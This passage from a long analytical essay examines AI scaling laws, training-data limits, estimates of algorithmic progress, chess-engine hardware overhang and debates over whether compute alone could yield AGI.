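| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.974 |
| Tenfold, split evenly | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.0546 | 0.0493 | 1.921 |
| Tenfold, all on size | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0366 | 0.0752 | 1.929 |
| Tenfold, all on data | 70 billion | 14 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0324 | 1.931 |

An even split lowers total loss by less than 3 percent. Most of the loss is E, which training cannot remove, but the rest falls by a third. The geometric mean of the probability the model assigns to the correct token rises from 13.9 to 14.6 percent, and a perfect predictor would reach only 16.2 percent.

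Spending the whole increase on model size works about as well as a 6.7-fold increase split evenly between model size and text, so the waste is modest at first, but it soon grows. If the text stays at 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model has a loss of 1.892, and no amount of compute can lower the loss further without more text. A developer who increases model size and text together reaches that loss with about 60 times Chinchilla's compute.

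Kaplan and colleagues recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. They estimated how well short training runs would do partly from the intermediate results of longer ones, but a long run does worse at that point than a run planned to end there. Their recommendation led developers to train a series of enormous models on only about 300 billion tokens each. Hoffmann and colleagues later concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

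### How the formula has held up

Later checks have supported the 20-to-1 ratio. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the model sizes DeepMind reported differed by up to 15.2 percent from those given by a standard calculation. They repeated the analysis with three versions of the sizes, and the ratio stayed close to 20 each time.

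The formula is less reliable for forecasting the loss of much larger models, and its errors grow as the gap in compute widens, according to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026). A more careful procedure can do much better. Marin, an open project that trains language models, published a forecast before the largest run in a series and came within 0.2 percent of the final loss, according to its *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. The forecast took 300 times less compute than the run. But the run used 10²³ FLOP, and the largest known training run has used about 5,000 times more.

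Forecasters can also be overconfident. In a simulation in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that the usual error bars are too narrow for predictions beyond the tested range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, advises treating a scaling law as a local empirical model, since its slope can change with training conditions. Such a model is good enough for planning the next run or two, but it gives little support for predicting AGI by extending the line ten orders of magnitude.

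Developers have stopped aiming for 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, that ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but companies also pay to run their models. Overtraining, which means training a smaller model on much more text, costs more for the same quality but makes the model cheaper to run. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) extends the argument to models that try each problem many times, where a low cost per attempt is especially important. Overtraining also uses up text faster.

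### Lower loss and useful ability

A small change in loss can go with a large change in what a model can do. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model trained with about the same compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens of text. The corrected formula gives it a loss of 2.000, just 1.3 percent higher than Chinchilla's. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0 percent and Chinchilla 67.6. Forecasters had expected the best score to be 63.4 percent in June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the subjects but worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

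Part of the reason is that loss counts every token equally. Most tokens in a solution to a physics problem are ordinary connecting words, and the few that carry the reasoning hardly affect the average. Scoring can also hide improvement. If the probability of the right answer on a four-option question rises from 10 to 25 percent while one wrong answer stays at 40, the model has improved a lot but still gets the question wrong. This happened with Marin's smaller models, whose benchmark scores stayed near chance below about 10²¹ FLOP while the probabilities of correct answers rose smoothly.

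A small improvement in accuracy can make a large difference on long tasks. If a job takes 100 steps and any error ruins it, a worker who gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes 37 percent of such jobs. At 99.9 percent per step, the worker finishes 90 percent.

Some of the gains from more training compute are predictable. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues found that a simple power law relates training compute to the logarithm of benchmark accuracy when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed. But each curve applies to a particular benchmark that someone has chosen, and that benchmark may leave out much of what people do at work.

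In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a debate between a believer in scaling and a sceptic. The sceptic observes that models already predict the next token better than people do, so loss can't measure the abilities people have that models still lack. He adds that GPT-4, then the best model, solved only 1.7 percent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test made from real software repairs.

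### What large systems could do by December 2026

Scores on harder tests have since risen sharply. Humanity's Last Exam consists of difficult questions from many academic fields. The best model scored 8 percent when Phan and colleagues introduced the test in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025). Anthropic reported a score of 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 with access to tools in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

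The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. Mazeika and colleagues, in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), found that the best agent did so on 2.5 percent of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

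These results don't isolate the effect of compute. If training compute followed its recent trend, it grew about nineteenfold between the two scores on Humanity's Last Exam, but developers also changed their training methods and data and gave their models tools. To measure compute's contribution, researchers would have to train the same kind of system on the same data with different amounts of compute. They routinely do this to measure the effect on loss, but the companies have not published such a comparison for freelance work or research mathematics. In the Riemann hypothesis case, a mathematician was also involved, and he says he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

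Epoch AI's index of capabilities suggests that how developers use compute matters a great deal, since the best models' scores have risen more than twice as fast as those of models that don't reason step by step. Reasoning models use plenty of compute, but more of it goes to practising problems and to working through steps before answering, and the formula for L covers neither use.

### How much text there is

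The even split in the worked example raised the data requirement from 1.4 trillion tokens to 4.4 trillion. Another tenfold increase in compute would raise it to 14 trillion, and developers would have to find that much text.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated the amount of text on the indexed web in *Will we run out of data?*. Google's index covers roughly 250 billion web pages, each with about 7,000 bytes of plain text. At four bytes per token, that comes to around 440 trillion tokens. Their median estimate, which allows for uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of that to four times as much.

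Much of the web's text is junk. Researchers think developers can use between 10 and 40 percent of it, after removing duplicates, without hurting performance much. But models can train on good text more than once. If a fifth is usable and a model goes through it four times, 510 trillion tokens of web text are equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens of training data, which is close to the researchers' estimate of the effective stock.

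The largest training sets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years. Villalobos and colleagues give 2028 as the median year in which one training run would use the whole stock, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Overtraining at five times the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters would bring the date forward by about a year. Some developers go much further. Meta trained the smallest version of Llama 3, which has only 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 100 times the recommended ratio.

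In an earlier version of the forecast, high-quality text would run out by 2026. Fortune (2024) attributes the change partly to new ways to get more out of existing data, including training on the same sources several times. People who forecast shortages often underestimate this sort of adjustment, and it is reasonable to expect more of it.

Still, the revised date looks about right so far. If the largest known run, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, had followed the 20-to-1 ratio, it would have needed about 41 trillion tokens, a tenth of the effective stock. When compute grows fivefold a year, the text needed for a balanced run grows by √5, or 2.2-fold. At that rate, a balanced run would need the whole effective stock in just under three years, which again gives 2028. Bryant and Liu (2026) report in *Practical Scaling Laws* that even the leading companies are starting to reuse text as the supply of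 new web pages runs low.

### Reading it again, making more, or looking elsewhere

Training on the same data repeatedly helps up to a point. Villalobos and colleagues conclude from the experiments in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that repetition can make a data set as useful as fresh data at most 3 to 15 times its size, and that reaching the upper end would take an impractical number of passes. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) proposes a way to calculate how many fresh tokens a repeated token is worth.

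A network that is too large for its data can start to memorize its examples, which makes it worse on anything new. Hoffmann's formula leaves this out, so in it a larger model always helps at least slightly. Bryant and Liu therefore add a term that rises with model size and falls with the amount of distinct data. They demonstrate the effect with a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, on which the best network had about 250,000 parameters and larger ones did worse, however long they trained. Their formula predicted held-out results better than five rivals in 16 of 18 comparisons. The best size depends on the training recipe, so a better recipe could raise it, but for any one recipe and data set, extra compute eventually stops helping.

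Models can also write large amounts of training text for other models. OpenAI's models alone reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But a model trained repeatedly on such text can drift away from how people write, until its output becomes uniform and unrealistic. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) adds that nobody can reliably check the quality of generated text on open-ended subjects. Data Stewards, summarizing a survey of the field called the AI Index, reports that mixing real and synthetic text can speed up training, but that the resulting models don't perform better than those trained on good real text.

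Demand for training data is growing exponentially, so even a very large new source is soon used up. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. Adding them to text would roughly quadruple the supply, but with demand growing 2.4-fold a year, that would delay a shortage by little more than a year and a half. Private messages and closed social networks would add a similar delay, but using them would seriously harm privacy. Hiring people to write is impractical, because ten million typists working eight hours a day would produce only 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Scientific records such as genome sequences are far more plentiful, but it isn't clear how much they can teach a language model.

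### Practice where answers can be checked

Reinforcement learning gets around the data shortage in some fields because it can train a model on problems without human solutions, as long as there is a way to check the answers. The model attempts each problem many times, a checker marks each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way by playing against itself, with the rules of the game determining who won. A proof checker can mark attempts in mathematics, and a set of tests can mark them in programming.

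A model can learn from practice only if it already succeeds occasionally. In 10,000 attempts, a model with a success rate of one in a hundred produces about 100 good solutions to learn from, while a model with a rate of one in a billion almost certainly produces none. So developers first train the model on human text, which makes it good enough for practice to work. Patel's believer expects a success rate of 1 in 100 to climb to 10 in 100 and then 90 in 100, after which the model moves on to harder problems.

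Compute thus becomes a source of training data, though it can take a lot of compute to produce each piece of feedback. A model training on ordinary text gets feedback at every token, while an attempt at a long proof may run to many thousands of tokens and yield only a single judgment of right or wrong.

In 2023 Patel's sceptic could say that nobody had shown reinforcement learning to add abilities, and that it only brought out ones the model already had. This is hard to maintain after three years in which reasoning models have come to far outperform other models. Even if the abilities were latent, nobody could use them until training brought them out. The sceptic's other worry, that many tasks are hard to check, has held up better. Proofs and programs are unusually easy to check, but it may take years to find out whether a legal strategy or a plan for a school worked, and each attempt gives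 only one result. Projects in the Remote Labor Index fall somewhere in between, since people can judge them once they are finished but have to look at each one.

### A child's words and a model's tokens

People learn language from far fewer words than large language models do. A child who hears 15,000 words a day would hear about 110 million by the age of twenty. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, which is about 110,000 times as many.

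Patel's sceptic uses a much lower figure, 20,000 years of human input. If a model still can't match a person after that much, he sees little reason to expect that two billion years' worth would be enough, just as no amount of jet fuel will get an airplane to the moon. He cites models that could name Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son. He also doubts that networks can learn by insight. He argues that a child who hears that the sun is at the centre of the solar system immediately sees the night sky differently, whereas a network has to be trained on the idea many times in many contexts.

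The scaling formula supports his point about efficiency. For 110 million words, or about 137 million tokens, the data term alone is 2.2, so even an infinitely large model would have a loss of about 4.0. It would typically give the right token a probability of less than 2 percent, compared with Chinchilla's 14 percent. This estimate is rough, because Hoffmann and colleagues tested nothing below five billion tokens and repeating the text would help somewhat. But it is clear enough to show that more compute won't make this method learn from as little text as a child does.

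The believer first replies that the comparison leaves out evolution, which shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years. But the small size of the genome suggests that people inherit mainly a good method of learning. If so, evolution explains why people learn efficiently, but it is no reason to think that larger networks will too.

Children also take in much more than words. If each of the million fibres in each optic nerve carries one byte a second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received around 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, about twice as many as Llama 3's training text contains. But children born blind still learn to talk and reason well, so sight can't account for most of the difference.

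The believer also blames how models are trained, since much of the data is irrelevant advertising and predicting the next word is an odd way to prepare for a job. Selecting better data would help, but if a tenth of the web is useful, selection accounts for only one of the five orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models need fewer examples to reach a given loss, which is somewhat more encouraging.

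The strongest reply is that AGI doesn't have to learn efficiently, since a company needs to train a model only once before copying it. If enough text exists, training on two million years' worth of it is just an expense. The sceptic thought there wasn't enough. He estimated that a model able to write a scientific paper would need 10³⁵ FLOP and five orders of magnitude more data than was available. By Villalobos and colleagues' count, the data shortage would be closer to three orders of magnitude. His compute estimate looks further off. All the AI chips running at the end of 2025 would need almost 700,000 years to perform 10³⁵ operations, yet within another year a model had done most of the work on a proof far longer than any scientific paper.

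Inefficient learning remains a serious handicap where data is scarce. A new employee learns a firm's habits, customers and filing system in a few months, from a handful of examples of each, but there aren't a trillion tokens about one office to train a model on. A model can take notes and read them back, which may be enough for many jobs, but AGI has to do essentially all cognitive work, including jobs that change every few weeks. Weighing the two sides in 2023, Patel gave a 70 percent chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30 percent chance that the sceptic was right.

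## Whether algorithms follow from hardware or are a separate obstacle

Patel's 70 percent was for scaling together with better algorithms. The possibility argument also depends on algorithms, since its last premise is that researchers who have the hardware can find suitable methods and data. That premise adds little to the one about hardware if methods follow almost automatically from faster computers. Otherwise, the hardware could exist for decades before researchers find methods that work. Better methods also affect when AGI could be built, because they reduce the compute needed.

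### Converting better methods into hardware

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods, measured by how much less compute reaches the same performance. Suppose that in 2020 it takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model to some standard, and that in 2022 it takes a quarter of that. Methods have become four times as efficient. A developer who spends 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 gets a model that would have taken 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the methods of 2020, and that larger number is its effective compute:

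effective compute = physical compute × gain in efficiency since a base year

The developer benefits as much as if its chips had become four times faster. At the recent rate of 49 percent a year, chip performance for the same money takes about three and a half years to quadruple.

If physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. A gap of seven orders of magnitude then closes in about six years, instead of the ten it would take with compute growth alone. Forecasts depend heavily on the rate of efficiency growth, and Ajeya Cotra's best-known forecast came out too late partly because she set that rate too low. But multiplying the two rates assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same pace if compute stopped growing.

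### Forty-four times less compute

The cleanest way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to compare how much computation old and new systems need in training to do a task equally well. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, as their baseline. Their copy of it put the right label among its five guesses for 79.1 percent of photographs. They trained later networks from public code and noted when each one reached that score. To calculate the computation each needed, they multiplied the FLOP per photograph by the number of photographs processed up to that point.

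EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the photographs, and each pass took half the arithmetic. GoogLeNet, an earlier network, used 2.6 times as much arithmetic per pass as AlexNet but needed only an eleventh as many passes. Efficiency doubled every 16 months on average over the seven years between AlexNet and EfficientNet, while Moore's law at its original pace would have made hardware 11 times better.

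The 44-fold gain depends on some small choices. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through its training data but had 99.6 percent of its final accuracy after 62. If its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also found that reducing the size of the weight corrections smoothly, instead of in sudden steps, often changed a network's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

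"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" estimates that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, because the largest AI experiments used 300,000 times more compute and image recognition became 25 times more efficient. This estimate applies the efficiency gain in image recognition to the whole field, but gains differ between tasks. In machine translation, the paper found a 61-fold gain in only three years.

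This kind of measurement can start only once a system can do the task, so it misses the advances that made the task possible. Hernandez and Brown give the example of DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games. Scaling DQN up until it played Go as well as AlphaGo might have taken a thousand times AlphaGo's compute or more, but nobody would run that experiment. AGI would also be a new ability, so gains on tasks that machines can already do could understate how much new algorithms can help.

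### Where language models' gains came from

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a formula like the one from Hoffmann and colleagues to the results of 231 models dated 2012 to 2023, but let each parameter and each token count for more every year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which is a gain of about 2.7-fold a year.

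If rates like this held from 2014 to 2023, methods became 22,000 times more efficient. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it accounts for more than half of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. But Ho and colleagues warned that they never observed a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one, between any two models in their data.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions that could explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain. They took a small modern Transformer, swapped its parts for older versions and measured how much more compute it needed. Most parts made less than a twofold difference. Together, the changes they tested made the Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that Transformers replaced, which reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the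 separate gains gives 21.7, so some of them overlapped. Even with generous allowances for changes they couldn't test, the total gain stayed below 100-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes and found that the Transformer's lead widened with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By extending the two curves to about 10²² FLOP, a typical large training budget in 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. Training on more text for each parameter, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, contributes another factor of 3.7, and all other changes contribute 2.6. Together these multiply to an efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that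 gain comes from the switch to Transformers and the increase in text per parameter, both of which save a larger factor as compute grows.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes how people can mistake the growing advantage of one new method for the arrival of several more. If a developer had adopted the Transformer in 2017 and never had another idea, its lead over an LSTM with the same compute would still grow each time it trained a larger model. Anyone who measured progress against LSTMs would conclude that the developer was inventing something every year. The choice of baseline can even determine whether any progress appears. A Transformer that uses only part of its network for each token improves by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so its growth rate against that baseline is zero.

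The evidence for this account is thin at large scales. The largest LSTM in the experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the factor of 352 comes from extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude. But if the account is roughly right, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress. If spending on training stopped rising, compute would grow only as chips improved, about 1.49-fold a year. Effective compute would then grow 4.5-fold a year if efficiency still improved threefold, but only 2.4-fold if efficiency improved 1.6-fold, which is about the rate for small models of a fixed size.

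### Why the estimates differ so much

The rate of 1.6 comes from a public contest in which people train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips as fast as they can. Everyone uses the same text, so better data can't help. Gundlach found in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) that nearly all the time saved came from doing less arithmetic, and little from running the chips more efficiently. Allowing for improvements in data since 2019 raised the rate to about 2.2.

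Data may matter more than algorithms. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han took a published model recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. Switching to newer text helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching to newer recipes helped as much as using 3.7 times. Changing both gave a gain of only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. They tested the models mostly on easy multiple-choice questions, and they suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which can tolerate more low-quality text. They also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, and a count of saved FLOP leaves this out.

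Estimates based on finished commercial models are usually higher. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the price of running a model that gets a given benchmark score, which has been falling five- to tenfold a year. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between companies, it attributes about threefold a year to better algorithms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has used to reach each level of a capability index. This method can give wild results when there are few models to compare. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that fivefold monthly improvement would be 5¹², or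 about 240 million-fold.

| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Accuracy on photographs | 1.7× |
| Gundlach | Loss, text and size of a small model | 1.6× |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Scores of small models on easy tests | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, extrapolated to the budgets of 2023 | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on standard texts | 2.7× |
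| *The Price of Progress* | Benchmark scores, by cost of running | 3× |
| Epoch AI | Capability, counting all stages of training | 10× (a best guess) |
| MIRI | Level on a capability index | 60× |

Anson Ho, who guessed tenfold for Epoch AI, gives an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. He also concedes that his earlier study wrongly assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, and that correcting this might make the growth rate up to nine times slower. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates and got 2.5-fold, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. He focused mainly on the compute needed to run models, which may not fall at the same rate as the compute needed to train them.

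Some of the highest figures partly measure how quickly a developer can copy an existing model. In a technique called distillation, a small model learns from the answers of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the language model BERT and took 3 percent of the compute, but the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Distillation could let developers build AGI with much less compute soon after the first one exists, but it can't help much with building the first one because there is no AGI to copy.

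Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They found that methods shared across the field improved 7.5-fold between roughly early 2023 and late 2024. Among major developers, the compute used by the smallest model to reach a modest score fell by a factor of 50. For the best models, though, they attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance to compute, which grew about 5,000-fold from the top model of the first period to the top model of the last.

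That comparison exaggerates the role of hardware. Its top model for the first period is Meta's Llama 2, although OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 several months earlier. At the usual rate of fivefold a year, the compute of leading models would have grown about 13-fold between the two periods, not 5,000-fold. The 7.5-fold gain in efficiency is much more impressive relative to that smaller increase.

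### A champion on a 1994 computer

Nobody can observe a hardware overhang directly, because the method that would use the spare hardware is unknown. In chess, though, people can run modern programs on old computers to find out how well those machines could have played.

The LessWrong user hippke tried this in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). He cut the thinking time of Stockfish 8, a leading modern chess program, to imitate slower machines. According to his follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Stockfish had a rating of about 3,400 on modern hardware and about 3,000 with the power of an ordinary 1997 PC. It fell to Kasparov's level with the power of a 486, a PC available in 1994. IBM needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov in 1997. Hippke estimated that chess had an overhang of about ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude of compute, but he allowed Stockfish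 a gigabyte of memory, which hardly any PC had in 1994.

Christiano's *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* asks whether new chess programs are better in general or mainly better at using new machines. To test this, hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, ran Rebel 6, a program from the mid-1990s, on a modern server. It played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, drew 18 and lost the rest. Rebel 6 was rated 2,415 on a 90-megahertz Pentium and about 2,690 on the server, while Stockfish 13 was rated 3,630. Faster hardware therefore closed 274 points, or 23 percent, of the 1,215-point gap between the old program on its old machine and the new program on a new one, which leaves 77 percent for better programming.

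This division between hardware and algorithms depends on which is upgraded first. Rebel gained 274 rating points from moving to modern hardware, while Stockfish 8 gained about 400, even though it started from a faster old machine. Better algorithms seem to have made the extra hardware more useful. Each further doubling of speed also tends to add less. For Houdini 3, another program, doubling the positions it examined per move added 237 rating points at 8,000 positions but only 79 at two million.

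As in chess, better algorithms have improved results in some other fields. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment with programs that solve SAT problems, a standard type of logic puzzle. Programs from 2019 running on 1999 computers solved about as many puzzles as programs from the early 2000s running on 2019 computers. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used modern techniques to retrain LeCun's 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. He cut its errors by 60 percent while keeping it the same size.

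But Hippke found that chess programs based on neural networks, which are more similar to today's AI, lose more strength on slow hardware than conventional programs do. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM likewise shrinks when less compute is available. Chess also has complete rules and an unambiguous winner, so developers don't need to collect data. Hippke's guess that future algorithms will use today's hardware 100 to 1,000 times better is an analogy with chess. It may be right, but the chess experiments can't confirm it.

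Chess shows that a hardware overhang can happen and last for years. A 1994 PC was powerful enough to play at the world champion's level, but its owners had no program that could do so.

### Do methods follow hardware?

One view is that better algorithms follow from better hardware. Hanson has suggested that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but that most need too much computation to explore until computers improve. AlexNet fits this view well, since its main ideas were known for more than twenty years before chips were fast enough to use them. Computers can also do some of the design work, as with EfficientNet, whose design came partly from an automatic search through possible networks. And if Gundlach and colleagues are right, most of the measured progress in language models needed only two good ideas and a lot of hardware.

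If algorithms follow from hardware, the argument that AGI is possible is nearly complete once the hardware exists. The 486 of 1994 is a difficult case for this view, because the hardware was available years before the method. Those who consider methods a separate bottleneck, as McCarthy did, can also cite the 61-fold gain in translation over three years, which was far too fast for better chips to explain.

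Stockfish can run on little compute, but developing it took a lot. Its developers test proposed changes by having volunteers' computers play tens of thousands of games, and a chess programmer in 1994 had nothing comparable. So the fact that it can run on a 486 doesn't show that people could have discovered its methods with the hardware of that era.

That points to a third view, that methods and compute are complements, each worth more when there is more of the other. Researchers at AI companies report that many ideas look good in small models and fail in large ones, so they can't tell which to keep without expensive trials. Small trials can also make a useful idea look bad. Training a model to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, as Ho points out, but it became important with models the size of GPT-4.

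Thomas Kwa uses a simple formula for this in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR is an organization that tests AI systems, and his model is mainly about how soon they will automate AI research. The part that matters here is

research output = L^α × C^ζ

where L is the amount of labour, C is the amount of compute, and the exponents α and ζ set how much each one contributes. Kwa guesses that labour's share of the two exponents is between 12 and 35 percent. If α is 0.25 and ζ is 0.75, ten times as much compute multiplies research output by 5.6, and ten times as many researchers multiply it by 1.8. With no compute or no researchers, the output is zero. The exponents are educated guesses, so the formula illustrates the view without being evidence for it.

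I think the evidence favours the view that hardware and algorithms are complements, at least for neural networks. This view explains why AlexNet wasn't feasible before graphics chips and why the chips alone weren't enough to produce it. It also makes the last premise of the possibility argument more plausible, since better hardware helps people find the missing methods, but it doesn't guarantee they will find them soon.

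### The hardware lottery

Hardware also affects which methods people find. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. A good idea that suits no existing machine can look like a failure for decades. Neural networks did poorly on the computers of the 1970s and succeeded later on graphics chips, which were developed to make video games more realistic.

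Hardware constrained the design of GoogLeNet. Its designers had theoretical reasons to want a sparse network, one with most of the possible connections missing. But the chips of the day were best at multiplying full blocks of numbers, so the designers looked for a network that would get some of the benefit of sparsity while still doing its arithmetic in full blocks. The resulting network was 4.3 times as efficient as AlexNet. Nobody knows what they would have built for chips that handled sparse networks well.

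Hooker worries that specialized chips make it more and more expensive to try unusual ideas. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this concern to Transformers. Chip makers optimize for Transformers, so an alternative that might be better in the long run could still lose because it has to compete on hardware built for them. One such alternative is text diffusion, which writes a rough version of a whole passage and then refines it.

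Algorithms also influence which hardware gets built. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) urges researchers to write algorithms for chips that don't exist yet, to give manufacturers a reason to make them. Nvidia's recent chips have special circuits for neural networks because these had already succeeded. This influence tends to reinforce approaches that have already succeeded, though, and manufacturers have little reason to build a chip for an idea that has never worked on anything.

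This could strengthen or weaken the argument that AGI can be built. A better route to AGI may have gone unnoticed because it runs badly on current chips, in which case compute estimates based on Transformers are too high. Or the current route may stop short of AGI, and the industry may have made it very expensive to try another. A graph of total FLOP/s can also be misleading, since the usefulness of a FLOP depends on the method.

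### A data centre in 1976

Nobody can test what Moravec and McCarthy would have achieved with one of today's largest data centres, at about 10²¹ FLOP/s, and engineers who could run it. Hernandez and Brown considered a milder version, giving a top research team of 2012 a huge amount of compute, but dropped it because they couldn't observe the result. They suggest that one could approximate it, at great expense, by isolating clever physicists and mathematicians from modern machine learning and having them work on its problems.

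The machine could have trained AlexNet in about half a millisecond at peak speed, and Chinchilla in around half an hour at 30 percent of peak. Moravec would not have had to wait hours for each trial of his robot program, and could have tried thousands of variations in a day.

He would still have needed to know what to vary. Paul Werbos had described the core of backpropagation, the method for correcting weights backwards through a network, in a 1974 thesis, but hardly anyone had noticed, and McCarthy considered it implausible that simple networks would learn much. Such doubts might not have lasted long with a machine that could test an idea in a morning. The method fits on a page, and people found it several times even with slow computers.

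Getting enough text would have been much harder. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and in 1976 most of the world's writing was on paper. At the typing speed that Villalobos and colleagues assume, typing in that much text would have taken 160,000 people a year. By Turing's estimate, the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* comes to only about 60 million tokens. A team with the data centre but only the *Britannica* to train on would have had more compute than it could use on language.

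Games would have been easier for the 1976 team, because a program can produce its own experience by playing itself. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned partly this way in the 1950s. I expect the team would have reached superhuman chess, and perhaps Go, within a few years. Moravec's confidence in raw computing power would look justified for games, and McCarthy's doubts for tasks that required records of what people know.

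### Twelve more orders of magnitude

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo similarly asked what people could have built with the ideas they had in 2020 if their computers had suddenly become a trillion times more powerful. His suggestions included an enormous language model, an agent trained on a huge library of video games, and a simulation of evolution. He thought at least one such project would probably produce AI that transforms the world.

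People who otherwise seem to agree are divided over whether a project using 2020 algorithms and far more compute could build AGI. Those who think it probably would work believe that what was missing in 2020 was mostly compute. Others expect it to produce only a more fluent GPT-3, which implies that something else was missing, so hardware trends should not change their minds.

The largest language model of 2020, GPT-3, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so the imaginary run has 3 × 10³⁵. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would need 10¹⁸ tokens of text, about 2,500 times the effective stock on the web. But the scaling formula suggests that with the 400 trillion tokens available, the loss from limited data would be only about 0.01, so a large enough model would predict text almost as well as anything can. This extrapolates the formula far beyond the range in which it has been tested. If the formula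 holds, the remaining doubt is whether a nearly perfect predictor of text would be an AGI, and more text wouldn't resolve that.

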